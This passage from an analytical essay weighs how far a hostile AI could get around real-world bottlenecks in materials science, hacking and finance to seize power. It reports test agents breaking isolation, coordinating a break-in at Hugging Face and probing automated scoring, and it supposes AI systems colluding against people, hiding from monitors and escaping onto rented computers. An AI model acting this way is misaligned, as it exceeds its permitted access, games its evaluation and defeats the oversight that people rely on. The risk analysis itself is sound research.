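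Amodei thinks that intelligence will gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing a test in cells that replaces one in live animals. He expects large gains in biology, where a few discoveries, such as new ways of reading or editing genes, account for much of the progress. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. They were missing an idea, which more thinking could have supplied.

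Amodei's later essay about risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses the same level of AI. Human constraints mainly limit an AI that follows society's rules. A hostile system could skip medical trials, but it would have to hide from the police or be strong enough to resist them.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the first essay, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, except perhaps for limits set by the laws of physics. But to gain a decisive advantage, a system would have to get around the bottlenecks before people noticed and responded, which is much harder than getting around them eventually.

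### Chemistry by calculation

An AI system could avoid slow experiments if it could calculate their results. Physicists already know the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary materials, the Schrödinger equation, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest groups of particles.

The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Suppose a computer divides space coarsely, into 10 points in each of three directions, so each electron has 1,000 possible positions. Because the electrons affect each other, the computer has to store a number for every combination of positions. That makes 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

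Physicists therefore use approximations, which trade accuracy for speed. In one widely used method, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and in a more accurate one it grows with the fourth power. The table assumes that with 100 electrons, the faster method takes one minute and the more accurate one takes 100 minutes.

| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
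|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A thousand times more computing power would let the more accurate method handle only 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

Even the more accurate method makes substantial errors. A material's band gap is the range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, one of the best practical methods missed the measured band gap by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. These are simple, pure crystals. A real sample also contains impurities and defects, and no calculation can allow for them until somebody has examined the sample.

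Finding better approximations takes skill, so an AI system might find some that people have missed. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded at a problem that many people thought would need far more computing power. But *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that proteins are an unusually favourable case. A program can predict a protein's shape from little more than the sequence of its building blocks, and materials have no equally convenient description.

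*AI is not taking over material science (for now)* is a conference report by titotal, a blogger with a PhD in the subject. Titotal found that AI had made simulations of moving atoms much faster and more accurate. But only about a quarter of the talks and posters at this leading conference focused on AI, and large language models were almost absent. Today's models are stronger than the ones those researchers had, so the report is better evidence of where the difficulties were than of how long they will last.

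For now, calculation mainly helps researchers decide what to test. According to Innovation News Network's *Accelerating materials innovation with AI*, an AI system called SCIGEN generated more than 10 million candidate materials, and a million of them passed a computer check for stability. The researchers then made two of the materials and confirmed their magnetic behaviour. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) says progress towards automated discovery is slow because there is no system connecting AI to experimental results, rather than because models are weak. More automated laboratories would help make that connection, and an AI system with enough money could pay for them.

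A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI argued that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket sooner than people could, but that somebody would still have to build and test it, and a supplier might send a part that didn't match its description. A reader who disagreed replied that engineers get new designs such as skyscrapers right the first time, without building trial versions, because they have good models and a lot of past data.

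The critic is right that data can replace tests, but someone must first collect the data. Engineers can trust a calculation for a new skyscraper because other people have spent more than a century testing steel and concrete. A radically new weapon would have no such history. The critic also argues that an AI system could get away with a few tests if it ran them fast enough, but each would still risk exposing it. A system that needed to act quickly would do better to use existing technology, or to work in a field where the experiments themselves run on computers.

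### Breaking into computers

Computer security is such a field. A program that tries to break into a computer can often detect within seconds whether it has succeeded, and trying again takes almost no effort. An attacker can also practise on copies of the target software.

AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 one model finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. If the steps were independent and one uncorrected error ruined a run, the model's success rate per step would be about 98.4 percent. With only ten runs, the true rate of finishing the whole attack could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. A real company's staff might also notice an intruder and disconnect the machines, so the success rate in a simulation is weak evidence of the rate against an alert defender.

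In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

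The breach shows that many copies can cooperate on an attack nobody asked for, and that their owners may be slow to notice. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. The agents had got into another company's computers, but they still depended on OpenAI for the computing power to run.

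Ricón's examples of cyberattacks by people show how much damage an intruder can do. In 2017 hackers stole information on 147 million people from the credit company Equifax, which took more than two months to notice. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, infected Iranian computers that had no internet connection and destroyed uranium centrifuges. In 2021 an American pipeline company paid about $5 million to hackers who had disrupted its operations.

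None of these attacks gave the hackers lasting control. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. The US government recovered most of the bitcoins the pipeline company had paid. Owners can usually unplug a hacked computer, restore their data and change their passwords. A bank can freeze stolen money if it acts in time. To keep what it had gained, an AI system would need computers, electricity and repairs that its opponents couldn't cut off.

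Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters". It might officially belong to human allies, or be a company's own data centre where the AI systems only seemed to be doing the company's work. If it grew strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. This is possible, but an AI system would have to hire people or build machines to do the work that a country's citizens do, such as growing food, repairing power lines and guarding borders.

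Large AI systems can also run in few places, which makes it harder for them to hide. Ricón argued in 2022 that a powerful model wouldn't fit on ordinary computers, so defenders could concentrate on protecting a handful of cloud companies. One of his reviewers thought he was underestimating how well separate machines could work together. Ricón cited a simulation in which training a large model on processors spread around the world was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower. Laptops can also now run models better than GPT-3, so a model as capable as one that needs a data centre today may need much less hardware in a few years, though by then defenders would have stronger models too.

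### Defenders with AI of their own

The rivals premise, that no opponent catches up in time, looks doubtful in computer security, because owners can use the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses and then repair them. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, but they also hope it will help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to do what its designers specified. Such software would also protect against human criminals, so it would be worth having even if no AI system tried to take power.

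An attacker still has an advantage, because it needs only one way in. If a network has 100 serious flaws and its defenders have an independent 99 percent chance of finding and fixing each one, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one remains. Many hospitals and factories also run old software that they can't easily replace. A proof that software is secure covers only what the designers thought to specify, and it doesn't stop an employee from believing a fake video call.

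Rival AI systems would also make it harder for an AI system to get rich quickly. Karnofsky suggests that a population of AI systems could earn money by trading in financial markets. A reader of Understanding AI replies that businesses with their own AI systems would already have taken the easy opportunities. This seems right for a system only a little ahead of its competitors. A system that was years ahead, or whose developer kept it secret, could still make a lot of money.

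If many companies and governments have powerful AI, perhaps no single system could dominate the others. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but that it fails if the AI systems have different goals from people and cooperate with each other. The contest would then be between all the AI systems and all the people. The systems would mostly behave well until they saw a good chance of winning together, much as people who hate their government often wait for a revolution before they fight it.

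Rivalry between AI systems therefore protects people only if the systems are sufficiently independent. Suppose a company uses five AI systems to watch for attacks, and each misses 10 percent of them. If their failures are independent, only one attack in 100,000 gets past all five. If the five are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, one in 10 gets through.

The same applies to loyalty. If a plot needs 20 unrelated systems, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it to people, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one does. Twenty copies with the same aims might all keep quiet. The Hugging Face breach is evidence that copies can cooperate against their developer's wishes, but it is only weak evidence that systems from rival companies or countries would, because the agents involved came from one company and were taking the same kind of test. Pizarro's men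 fought each other and still kept Peru, but they had more in common with each other than with the Incas. Nobody knows whether AI systems from different developers would have more in common with each other than with people.

Running fewer AI systems would not necessarily be safer. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people, out of caution, run human-level AI on only a small share of the available computers. A single system that escaped could then rent some of the other computers and copy itself onto them, with few other AI systems to compete with it or raise the alarm.

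People could also lose control without any plot. The Understanding AI writer predicts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" in which no system takes over the world. Even in such an economy, automated firms might outcompete the rest, as Patel expects. A company whose managers insist on approving every decision might lose customers to one that lets its AI systems act immediately. Each owner would then have a reason to hand more decisions to AI, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Ricón mentions this kind of gradual loss of control but leaves it out of his analysis.

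Competition of this kind would probably be slower than an attack. Suppose that fully automated firms start with 1 percent of the economy and grow by 20 percent a year, while all other firms grow by 5 percent. The automated firms would take about 34 years to reach half the economy. If they grew by 50 percent a year, they would take about 13. In either case, governments would have years to tax the firms, restrict them or require human approval for important decisions. But a country that did so might fall behind those that didn't, which could discourage its government from acting.
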